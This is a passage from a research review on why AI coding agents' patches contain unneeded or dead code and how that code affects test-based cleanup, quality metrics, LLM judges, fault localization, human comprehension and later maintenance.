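Mathai and colleagues say the extra lines come from the agent's search for a solution. When one idea fails the tests, the agent tries another and never deletes the code for the first.

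The kernel patch partly fits this account. Two of its four unneeded edits came from rounds that ended in failed tests, but the other two came from the successful round. Across the whole kernel set, the first pass, which deletes entire rounds, made about a third of the line deletions for SWE-agent, half for CrashFixer and OpenHands, and two thirds for mini-SWE-agent. The other removed lines came from rounds that also contained something the patch needed.

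Even a round that can be removed entirely may not be an abandoned attempt, since the agent may have deliberately added a guard as part of its fix. Mathai and colleagues did not sort the edits by purpose or compare the agents with ones that couldn't retry. Their experiments are good evidence that many patches contain removable lines, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* and found little support for it. They took 7,660 passing patches that 18 models wrote with the agent GitHub Copilot CLI and split each into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They then reverted one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. They also traced each block to the step in which the agent wrote it, and used a language model to label most of those steps by purpose.

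On SWE-bench Verified, 3,987 blocks of program code were unneeded by this test. The agent added only 154 of them, or about 4%, while exploring, reproducing the bug or trying out a hypothesis. It added 83% while writing the fix and 11% while revising it. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, exploratory steps again accounted for about 4% of the unneeded code.

The search explanation could still be partly right, because a failed first attempt at the fix could be labeled as a fix step. But only about a tenth of all code blocks came from revising a fix, which suggests that agents rarely made several attempts. Goel and colleagues also cut each run off when the agent's own tests first passed. This removed only 2% of the code blocks from the affected patches, so the agents added little unneeded code after that point, though the patches may still contain leftovers from earlier in the run.

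Models also write unneeded code when they cannot run tests and try again. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One function needed a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and type conversions, and the result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

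*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compares 28 repair systems and provides some evidence for the search explanation. Patches from systems that revise in several rounds were longer than the developers' patches, and the excess was about four times as large as for the other systems. However, the two groups of systems also differ in other ways, and some of the extra length is tests and scripts for reproducing the bug.

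Code left over from the search for a fix is therefore a plausible source of unneeded code in long repairs, such as those of kernel bugs, where the agents needed several rounds. It seems to be a minor source for newer models on SWE-bench Verified, where most of the unneeded code was already in the model's first version of the fix.

### Removable code that runs

Some removable code, like the three conditions in `average(xs)`, runs in every test and can make a test fail if it is wrong. Changing the condition in statement 8 from `n > 1000` to `n > 0` would send the list [1, 2] to the faulty branch, and the test would fail because the function would return 1 instead of 1.5. The tests still pass if the condition and its branch are deleted.

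Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in real patches that agents had written for SWE-bench tasks. The benchmark's tests caught 83.4% of the bugs in needed blocks and 31.2% of those in unneeded blocks, so the tests must have run at least some of the unneeded code here too.

Human code can often be deleted without failing a test, too. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) describes a tool that removes the body of each function a test suite runs, substitutes a fixed return value if the function needs one, and reruns the suite. If no test fails, the function is "pseudo-tested". *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites an analysis of 19 open-source projects in which the median share of such functions was 10.1%. A typical project is unlikely to have that many useless functions, so many of these results must come from weak tests.

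Goel and colleagues ran the same deletion test on the developers' own patches for SWE-bench Verified, and it marked 434 of the 1,317 code blocks as unneeded. On average, it marked 14% of the blocks in a developer's patch, compared with 11% in an agent's. Judged by the tests alone, these agents seem to leave slightly less unneeded code than people do.

To see what the unneeded blocks do, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write calls to the changed code. They ran the calls on the agent's patch with and without the block, and on the developers' version. These are the results for the 3,559 unneeded agent blocks that they could check:

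| Comparison with the developers' version | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It behaves like the agent's patch with the block | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| It behaves like the agent's patch without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or it matches neither | 302 | 8.5% |
| The block made no difference in any call | 408 | 11.5% |

The first row is code that the task probably needs but the tests don't check. The second is behaviour that the developers' patch doesn't have, such as an error that the agent's code raises or suppresses. Only the last row resembles dead code in the strict sense, and Goel and colleagues describe it as inert guards and duplicate checks. It makes up about 3% of all code blocks in the agents' patches. This figure excludes dead lines inside needed blocks and could include blocks whose effect the calls failed to trigger.

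Whether agents leave more unneeded code than people depends mostly on the definition of "unneeded". If the blocks in the first row count as needed, the comparison with people reverses, with 7.5% of an average agent patch unneeded and 3% of a developer's. But this stricter check favours developers because their own patch is the standard, so any block of theirs that changes behaviour automatically counts as needed. If the same rule applies to agents, the two are less than one percentage point apart.

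Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Across the 18 models, the share of tasks solved was unrelated to the amount of unneeded code, but on DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more of it.

### Deleting code that the tests don't check

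If a tool deletes everything from `average(xs)` that the three tests allow, this is left:

```python
def average(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    n = len(xs)
    return total / n
```

The shortened function lacks both the faulty branch for long lists and the guard for the empty list. Losing the guard is harmless as long as the task rules out empty lists. If the task allowed them and expected 0, but no test included one, the shortened function would crash on an empty list, which the original handled correctly. A tool that relies on the tests can't distinguish this new fault from the repair made by deleting the long-list branch.

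Tools that strip unused features from large programs have this problem. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of automatic tools with 11 C programs reduced by hand to the features a user wanted. Tools that rely on test runs, some of them based on delta debugging, removed up to 94% of the code that should have stayed. They often deleted error handling, because tests rarely trigger errors. In concurrent programs, they often deleted the code that keeps parallel parts from interfering with each other, which may cause failures only under heavy use. These tools look for code to remove across an entire program, so the 94% figure does not predict the rate for patches.

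Automated repair tools can also pass tests by deleting functionality instead of fixing the bug. GenProg, an early example, used genetic programming to search for patches that passed the tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found that 104 of its 110 passing patches amounted to deleting functionality. Some of the patches from GenProg and two similar tools removed critical checks and created new security holes. Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It correctly repaired three bugs, while GenProg correctly repaired two.

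Estimates of how often deleting code breaks an agent's patch differ widely. TRIM broke three of the roughly 93 SWE-bench patches it shortened. Goel and colleagues tried a similar clean-up on 2,495 patches, using the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones, and 10.9% then failed the benchmark's tests. More than half of the 2,495 had only one code block, which the procedure never deletes, so it broke roughly a quarter of the patches it could change. The two experiments used different models, tests and units of deletion, and it isn't clear which explains the gap.

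Goel and colleagues also had models justify each block of their own patches and drop any they couldn't. The table compares this self-review with deletion under test, using the stricter check to decide which blocks were unneeded.

| Method | Deleted blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks found | Patches still passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Agent's tests and the project's | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
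| Model reviews its own patch | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |

Even with both sets of tests, more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, mostly because they implemented behaviour that neither set checked. The models' own reviews were safer but missed nearly two thirds of the unneeded code. Deleting only the blocks that both the tests and the review marked as unneeded was about as safe as using the review alone, with 98.3% of patches still passing, but it removed only 27.1% of the unneeded blocks.

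## How dead code changes quality scores and readers' judgements

Deleting removable code doesn't change the test results, but it changes most other scores that a benchmark might report and makes some of them worse. It can also change what a person or a model concludes from reading the program.

### Scores for one function with and without dead code

The table compares the ten-statement `average(xs)` from the first section with three shortened versions. All four pass the same three tests.

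| Version | Statements | Cyclomatic complexity | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Tokens matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 10 | 4 | 70% | 50% | 16 of 54 (30%) |
| Without the unused maximum (5) | 9 | 4 | 67% | 50% | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Without the impossible condition (6, 7) | 8 | 3 | 75% | 50% | 16 of 47 (34%) |
| Without all removable code | 3 | 1 | 100% | no branches | 16 of 22 (73%) |

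Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which for simple code is the number of conditions plus one. The original has three conditions, so its complexity is 4. Removing the impossible condition lowers this to 3, because a condition that can never be true adds as much complexity as one that users depend on. Removing all three conditions lowers it to 1. The unused maximum doesn't affect complexity because it adds no path.

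Deleting dead code can raise or lower line coverage. Deleting statement 7 together with its condition raises coverage to 75%, because statement 7 never runs. Statement 5 runs in every test, so deleting it lowers coverage to 67%. A model could also raise its coverage by adding useless statements. With ten more assignments like statement 5, the tests would run 17 of 20 statements, or 85%.

Another common score, the maintainability index, combines the number of lines, the cyclomatic complexity and a count of operators and operands. An unneeded guard increases all three, which lowers the index. But deleting useful code raises the index, and Kadam lists a case in which deleted code received a perfect maintainability score. He also cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and generated functions, in which complexity measures added little information after the researchers controlled for size.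 A benchmark that reports both length and complexity may therefore be measuring mostly the same thing.

The last column of the table shows the simplest component of a text-similarity score, the share of the candidate's tokens (here names, numbers, operators and punctuation) that match a token in the one-line reference solution. The count includes the `def` line, and each reference token can be matched only once. Deleting dead code raises the share because it reduces the total number of tokens but not the number of matches.

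Full similarity scores also compare longer stretches of code. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) adds to this text matching by comparing the programs' syntax trees and how data flows between variables. Dead code can lower the scores for both comparisons. *ReCode* (2022), an early robustness benchmark, explains that inserted dead code adds conditions, loops and variables, which change the syntax and the data flow. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports lower scores for inserted dead code than for most other changes that preserve a program's meaning.

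However, dead code lowers a similarity score only when the human-written reference doesn't contain the same code. If the human solution also began by returning 0 for an empty list, adding that check to the three-statement version would raise the share of matching tokens from 73% to 81%, even though the code passes every test without it.

### The patch-bloat ratio

Patch length is much easier to measure than dead code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the patches that models submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, using mini-SWE-agent, with the developers' own. They kept only the tasks that a model had solved, and removed new files, changes to tests and anything not written in Python from both patches. They then calculated

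$$\text{bloat ratio} = \frac{\text{characters in the agent's patch}}{\text{characters in the human patch}}$$

and called a patch bloated if the ratio was above 1.5.

More than 15% of each model's successful patches were bloated. A model's average ratio was largely unrelated to the share of tasks it solved, and newer models tended to have higher ratios. Removing new files keeps scratch scripts out of the count but also excludes any new files the solution needs.

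A long patch need not contain any dead code. Here is another way to write the body of `average(xs)`:

```python
total = 0
n = 0
for x in xs:
    total += x
    n += 1
return total / n
```

Not counting indentation, this is 2.4 times as long as `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, yet deleting any line breaks it. The ratio for `return sum(xs) / max(len(xs), 1)` is only 1.3, although the three tests would still pass without the call to `max`. With a threshold of 1.5, the measure would flag the version without dead code and miss the version with it.

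Wang, Yang and colleagues also had two models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label the reasons why patches were longer than the human ones. A patch could have several labels:

| Reason for the extra length | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|
| Wordier code for the same fix | about 60% |
| Changes beyond the task | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive code | 20–30% |
| Too many comments or too much documentation | 20–30% |
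| Unneeded abstraction | about 10% |

Only the defensive code is close to dead code, and some of those guards may catch real errors. The prompt also told the models to assume that the human patch was minimal and optimal, so they had little reason to judge the extra code in a longer patch useful. In a separate check of all the solved tasks, both models found at least one difference in behaviour from the human patch in 57% of cases. Much of the extra code therefore probably does something, though it may not be something anyone wanted.

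Agents' patches are sometimes shorter than human ones. On *SWE-CI* (2026), where agents maintain projects over part of their commit history, successful model solutions changed fewer lines than human ones but had a lower maintainability index. *SWE-CI* attributes this to developers using extra lines for abstraction and modular structure. If that is right, a short patch can also be harder to maintain, and changing fewer lines than a human is not evidence of better code.

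### Model judges and functions that nothing calls

Some benchmarks use a language model to judge generated code, and this judge could penalise dead code explicitly. One scheme in the survey *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) lists redundant code and unused variables as minor problems that do not affect execution.

But LLM judges are poor at grading quality in general. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) tested whether they could pick out the best programs among those that work, and concluded that they still could not. Kadam cites a comparison in which models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

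The evidence is better on how dead code affects a judge's verdict on correctness. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 contest problems for each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution for each problem. They inserted a complete function from an unrelated solution at the top of each program. Nothing called the function, so it could not affect the result. Six models then judged whether each program was correct, given only the task description and the code.

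One such function changed the judges' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, with no consistent direction. On Python, GPT-4o became stricter, and the share of correct programs it accepted fell from 84.7% to 77.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient. Moon and colleagues then gave Gemini programs with more of these functions:

| Functions added | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
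|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Gemini accepted more than half of the incorrect programs when they contained eight unused functions. Even when it was asked to write test cases before judging, a single unused function raised the share of incorrect programs it accepted by about five percentage points.

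Adding eight unused functions made the correct programs almost six times as long, far more padding than a typical generated program is likely to contain. Moon and colleagues point out that the experiment can't separate the effect of dead code from that of length. Other irrelevant details had a larger effect than a single unused function. For example, a comment describing the wrong task changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average. All six judges are old by late 2026, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

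*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judging models were more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people. If a benchmark uses a model to compare agents' patches with human ones, this bias could hide clutter in the agents' patches.

### Finding faults, vulnerabilities and similar programs

The largest reported effect is on finding faults. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, planted one-line faults, such as a loop that runs once too often, in 1,307 Python and Java programs. They gave ten models each program with a description of what it should do, and asked for the number of the faulty line. Whenever a model found the fault, they changed the program without affecting its behaviour and asked the same model again, with no record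 of its first answer.

After dead code was inserted, the models found the fault in only 20.4% of the programs where they had found it the first time. One program simulated a self-driving car and had a fault in the car's vertical movement. The inserted block, which could never run, contained a function for debugging sensor values, and the model blamed a logging call inside it.

The fall in accuracy from 100% to 20.4% probably exaggerates the effect of dead code. Haroon and colleagues selected programs the model had just succeeded on, and if its answers vary between attempts, it would sometimes fail the second time even on an unchanged program. Comparing the different changes is safer because the same selection applied to all of them. Accuracy was 20.4% with dead code, 25.6% with misleading comments and 29.0% with misleading variable names, so dead code was the most harmful of the three.

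Part of that harm may come from the position of the inserted lines, because code inserted above a fault pushes it further down the program. Of the faults that models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. The experiment is still more relevant to generated programs than one that inserts unrelated functions, because the model under test wrote the dead code itself. The newest of the ten models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer versions of Claude and Gemini had improved by only one or two points.

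Recent figures for vulnerability detection mostly combine dead code with other harmless changes. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) applied 16 kinds of change, including inserted dead code and altered comments and spacing, to a standard set of 2,732 functions. In 49% of cases, two small models, VulBERTa and PLBART, changed their prediction of whether a function was defective. The DCE-LLM paper by Chen and colleagues cites a 2023 experiment in which dead code alone lowered accuracy by up to 12.7%.

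One possible defence is to remove irrelevant code before the model reads the program. *LLMxCPG* (2025) extracts a slice, which contains only the parts of the program relevant to the suspected vulnerability. This removes most inserted code that is unrelated to the vulnerability.

Repeated insertions also make clone detection, the task of recognising programs that do the same thing, much less accurate. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) inserted extra declarations or computations into programs in four rounds. On one of its two datasets, added declarations lowered F1 by a median of 1.9 points after one round and 27.1 after four. Added computations lowered it by about 25 points after one round and 70.3 after four. So a detector that can handle one unused variable may still fail on a program with much more dead code.

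*CodeCrash* (2025) tested how well models predict a program's behaviour by asking them to find an input that would produce a given output. Several changes to the code, including dead code, together lowered their accuracy by 26.6% on average, relative to the original programs. The task also has an unusual weakness, because several inputs can be correct and a model can sometimes find one without working through every branch.

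### Experiments with people

*A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code*, by Romano, Vendome and colleagues, reports four experiments with a total of 83 students, a few of whom had worked in industry. The programs were LaTazza, a small Java application for selling drinks, and two much larger ones, the media player aTunes and the drawing editor LaTeXDraw. One researcher removed the unused methods and classes from each program. He ran the program to see which methods executed, then inspected the others by hand before deleting any.

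Each student received either the original or the cleaned version at random, and nobody told them what the experiment was about. In three of the experiments, they answered five questions about how the program worked:

| Program and participants | Fully correct answers, cleaned version | Fully correct answers, with dead code | Average time, cleaned version | Average time, with dead code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
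| LaTazza, 47 students | 68% | 55% | 35 min | 34 min |
| aTunes, 19 students | 51% | 20% | 87 min | 83 min |
| aTunes, 11 students | 48% | 13% | 56 min | 48 min |

Students whose version contained dead code did worse in all three experiments, and the difference was statistically significant for the three combined. The smallest experiment alone is compatible with no effect. The difference in time was not significant, so dead code seems to have led students to wrong or incomplete answers without slowing them down.

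Dead code had a less clear effect on how well students changed the program. The 47 students who had already answered questions about LaTazza then attempted five changes to it. They completed 54% correctly in the cleaned version and 53% in the version with dead code, in nearly the same time. But the students working with dead code mistakenly edited it 14 times, and their solution was wrong in 10 of those cases.

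In the fourth experiment, six students made four changes to LaTeXDraw without studying it first. The three who had a version cleaned of dead code took 153 minutes on average and completed 42% of the changes, while the other three took 182 minutes and completed 33%. These groups are too small to support a conclusion, and the slowest student had the cleaned version. Still, dead code can mislead a programmer. For one of the changes, two of the three students with dead code edited only dead methods, so their work had no effect on the program.

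LaTeXDraw has good examples of such traps. Its class for dots has methods called `rescaleX` and `rescaleY`, which look like the obvious place to change how a dot scales. Nothing in the program can call them for a dot, and they contain a bug that would move the dot instead of resizing it.

Romano and colleagues chose questions and changes that involved the dead code, so the results probably overstate its effect on ordinary work. Dead code had a larger effect on answers in aTunes, where the cleaning removed 7% of the methods, than in LaTazza, where it removed 38%, so the amount of dead code does not seem to have been the most important factor. The students and questions also differed between the two programs, but the pattern fits the idea that a few misleading methods in a large, unfamiliar program do more harm than many in a small one.

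None of the four experiments used code written by a language model. The results should apply best when an agent leaves behind an entire function with a plausible name, because a reader searching for the right place to make a change faces the same problem whoever wrote the code. A redundant check inside a short function adds a line or two to read, but it is less likely to send a reader to the wrong part of the program. A reviewer who reads a patch soon after an agent has written it also has the task description, which the students did not have for the code they explored.

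Researchers could test this directly by taking agents' patches that pass their tests, deleting code that is certainly dead, and giving developers either the original or the trimmed version to review and extend. They should also include patches with extra code that has an effect, since such code seems to be more common in agents' patches than code with no effect.

### Which scores to compute before and after removal

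A benchmark that reports more than test results has to decide whether to score a program as submitted or after removing its dead code. Either choice alone leaves something out:

| Score | What scoring only the submitted program hides | What scoring only the cleaned program hides |
|---|---|---|
| Length and complexity | how much of the total is dead code | how much code a reviewer has to read |
| Coverage | whether the missing lines are unreachable or just untested | gaps in the tests, if the cleaning deletes whatever the tests don't run |
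| Similarity to the reference | whether a low score comes from dead code or from a different solution | any dead code that the model added |
| A judge's verdict | how far dead code swayed the judge | the verdict on the program that users would receive |

Length, complexity and judges' verdicts are worth reporting both with and without the dead code. The drop in length or complexity after removal measures how much the dead code contributed, and a change in a judge's verdict on correctness suggests that the judge is unreliable. Similarity to the reference program is less useful, with or without the dead code, because a correct program can look nothing like the human-written one.

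The scores also depend on how dead code is removed. Removing only statement 5 and the unreachable pair 6 and 7 from `average(xs)` leaves seven statements, a complexity of 3 and line coverage of 71%. The faulty branch for long lists and the guard for the empty list are still there. Deletion under test leaves three statements and coverage of 100%, but that 100% is not evidence of good tests, because the procedure deletes the code that the tests miss. Coverage is therefore best computed before any deletion under test, though it can be computed again after removing code that is certainly unreachable.

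Designers should clean the human reference in the same way, since developers' patches also contain code that deletion under test would remove. If they cleaned only the agent's patch, the bloat ratio would make agents look more concise than they are. They should also run the cleaned program on tests that weren't used in the cleaning, because a new failure would show that the procedure had deleted something useful.

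Kadam recommends reporting quality scores both for all programs and for correct ones alone, because a program that does almost nothing can look simple and clean. He also recommends keeping at least one measure of each quality out of the process that improves the code, so that a model can't learn to satisfy every measure.

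## Experiments with repeated edits and quality instructions

Most of the experiments so far examined a program at a single moment. Real programs keep changing, and with each change an agent can leave old code behind, copy existing code or encounter a guard added earlier. Several experiments from 2026 follow agents through a series of changes. Their measures of redundancy and maintainability include dead code but don't count it separately.

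### Extending a program the agent wrote earlier

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight "checkpoints", for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own earlier files, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent writes a code-search tool that at first handles only Python files. Later checkpoints add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes, so an agent that built everything around Python has to rework its program or copy parts of it.

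The specifications describe only what the program should accept and produce, with a few examples. The agent never sees the tests or their results. The tests cover the stated features, further cases, error handling and everything from earlier checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues measure redundancy with a score called verbosity:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{|\text{lines flagged by a rule} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

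A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 60 duplicated lines, and 20 lines are both, its verbosity is 90 out of 200, or 0.45.

The paper's 137 rules for wasteful patterns are drawn from agent-written code, best practices and complaints on social media. Its example of verbose code contains single-use variables and checks for empty lists. But the paper doesn't list the rules or give the number that concern dead branches or needless checks, so the published scores don't show how much of the verbosity is dead code.

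The duplicated lines need not be dead at all:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)

def average_score(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

If the program calls both functions, neither is dead, and deleting either one would break the program. If nothing calls `average` any more, half of this code is dead. A tool that detects duplicates this short would measure the same verbosity in both cases.

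### How redundancy grew

Across 15 models, verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs through a problem. Structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, rose in 77% of runs. No model passed every test for a whole problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the checkpoints.

The increase in verbosity came almost entirely from duplicated code. Duplication grew by 96%, while rule violations per line grew by only 0.3%. Those violations include any dead code that the rules catch, so there is little sign here that such code took up a growing share of the programs. Its total amount could still have grown as the programs got longer, and the rules may miss many kinds of dead code.

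Orlanski and colleagues also scored 473 open-source Python repositories. Average verbosity was 2.3 times as high in the agents' programs (0.44) as in the repositories (0.19). Small hobby projects scored about the same as the most popular ones, so the gap doesn't come only from comparing agents with famous projects. However, the repositories do different things from the benchmark programs, and a high score can reflect a deliberate choice. The `transformers` library scored 0.451, mainly because its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of models.

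Human projects also tend to become more verbose. Among 378 repositories with at least five sampled versions, 68% ended with a higher verbosity score than they started with, compared with 75.5% for agents. The size of the increase differed more, with verbosity rising by 0.0144 per checkpoint for agents and by a median of 0.0022 between sampled versions of a repository. The two rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint can add a large feature to a small program, while most of the repositories had years of earlier code.

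Newer models seem to do better on structural erosion. Kadam ran SlopCodeBench on 13 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The correlation between erosion and the share of DeepSWE tasks a model solved was −0.97, so stronger models spread complexity more evenly. Three much weaker models probably account for part of this correlation, since they solved 10% to 18% of the DeepSWE tasks while the other ten solved 55% to 77%. Kadam used erosion, not verbosity, as the measure, so the result doesn't show whether newer models write less redundant code.

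### Rewriting functions that already exist

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, studied copying more directly. Their benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five tasks each, set in five established Python libraries. The agent's code stays in the library from one task to the next. Each task has a reference solution that calls functions from the original library and, after the first task, functions from earlier tasks. The researchers check whether the agent's code calls the same functions.

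An existing function counts as reimplemented if new code calls at least 80% of the functions it calls but does not call the function itself. Suppose an existing function uses five others to load, clean, sort, add up and round some numbers. New code that calls four of those five, without calling the existing function, counts as a reimplementation. The measure excludes functions that call fewer than three others, not counting Python's built-in ones, so it would never flag a second copy of `average(xs)`.

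Four models, each running in two agent programs, attempted 3,000 tasks in total. The share of task chains containing a reimplemented function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. The final share was 25% to 33% for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and 51% to 69% for the other three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3). Pass rates barely changed over the same five tasks.

The rise to 50.8% does not mean that agents duplicated code more often as the projects grew. A chain keeps counting after its first reimplementation, so the figure can only go up. If every task had the same 13.8% chance of adding one, about 52% of the chains would contain one after five tasks:

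$$1 - (1 - 0.138)^5 \approx 0.52$$

The functions that agents called are better evidence that they changed their behaviour. Agents used 83.9% of the relevant functions from their own earlier work in the second task and 69.1% in the fifth, although they opened nearly all of that code every time. They also read less of the original library, looking at 83.6% of its relevant functions in the first task and 35.4% in the fifth.

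When a model reimplements code that the library already has, the code for the new task uses the new version, and other parts of the library may still use the old one. The old version is dead only if nothing calls it any longer, which RepoReuse does not check.

### The same later task on human and agent code

SlopCodeBench offers little evidence that redundant code makes later changes harder. The pass rate at the next checkpoint had a correlation of only −0.04 with a program's share of duplicated lines and −0.05 with its rule violations per line. Longer programs did somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.21. The tasks also change as the programs grow, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the code from that of the task.

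Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, kept the later task the same for human and agent code. They took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and emptied some functions in each project. An agent then rewrote those functions from a description. They kept the result only if it passed the existing regression tests and did not already solve the benchmark's issue. The same model then tried to solve the issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's.

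*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an ICML 2026 abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that agent code consistently led to more failures, with success rates falling by 1.0 to 13.0 percentage points. In the detailed results, however, 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark had a lower success rate on agent code, three had a higher one and one was tied. The changes ranged from a fall of 13.1 points to a rise of 6.2, although the 6.2-point rise came from a benchmark with only 16 shared tasks.

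Adding up the results for the 406 tasks that all four models shared gives a clearer picture:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 (53.2%) | 191 (47.0%) | −6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46.1%) | 187 (46.1%) | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52.2%) | 173 (42.6%) | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53.4%) | 192 (47.3%) | −6.2 points |

The average drop is about 5.5 points, but GPT-5 did equally well on both kinds of code. Each attempt ran only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. The overall direction is more reliable, because in the full data, 64.3% of the 454 cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded were successes on human code.

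### Guards that cause trouble later

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which of the two attempts would succeed. Extra length and complexity in the agent's first version didn't predict this, but changes to input checks, fallback values or error handling did. When the agent's version differed from the human one in this way, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

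The short function for averages shows how this can happen. Suppose the human version raises an error on an empty list and the agent's version returns 0. Both pass because the tests contain no empty list. The next task is a report that should leave out any group without data, and the agent writes it to skip a group when the function raises an error. This works with the human version, but the agent's version raises no error, so the report shows an average of 0 for the empty group. The guard that returns 0 was not executed during the first task, but it was not dead code, and it caused a failure as soon as an empty list reached it.

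Such changes explain only part of the gap. A language model reviewed 262 cases in which the attempt on agent code failed, the attempt on human code succeeded, and the agent's first version differed in more than style. It traced 54 of the failures (20.6%) to a difference that was still in the code. Some of these differences did not involve input checks or error handling, such as a change in the form of a returned value. The category of input checks and error handling also includes missing checks and different types of error, not just extra guards.

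Some of the extra input handling may have come from the task descriptions rather than the agents' own habits. A language model wrote these descriptions, which had a section on edge cases. One published description includes an instruction to handle a model with no outputs "gracefully" by returning a matrix of zeros. The models may also have seen the human code in training, which would make that code easier for them to work with.

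### Instructions to write cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether prompts could prevent redundancy. The standard prompt contained only instructions to solve the problem and keep track of the packages the program needed. The "anti-slop" prompt contained instructions to write clean code and minimise patterns such as "extra defensive checks", single-use variables and trivial wrappers.

| Model | Verbosity, standard prompt | Verbosity, anti-slop prompt | Checkpoints passed, standard | Checkpoints passed, anti-slop |
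|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.46 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The prompt lowered verbosity by about a third, so agents can evidently write less redundant code when asked. But their programs still tended to get worse at about the same rate from one checkpoint to the next. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints with this prompt.

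The effect on correctness is less certain. GPT 5.5 passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints with the standard prompt and 18 with the anti-slop prompt, but each figure comes from a single run. A second prompt, which told agents to plan first and included the list of patterns to minimise, reduced verbosity less than the anti-slop prompt did and lowered the pass rate for all three models. On average, the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1%. Some hidden tests check error handling, so an agent trying to avoid needless checks may also omit one that the tests require, but the results are not broken down in a way that would confirm this.

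In RepoReuse, a list of existing functions helped more than their source code did. Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-plus different information about its earlier work, while leaving all its earlier code in the library:

| Information in the prompt | Own functions reused | Chains with a reimplementation after five tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 89.3% | 30.4% |
| List of functions and what they do | 67.8% | 69.3% | 30.4% |
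| Full source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 27.7% |

The prompt with the list also encouraged the agent to reuse the functions, while the prompt with the source code did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the encouragement. The list also had a drawback, because the agent opened half as many files with it as with no information, and reused less of the original library.

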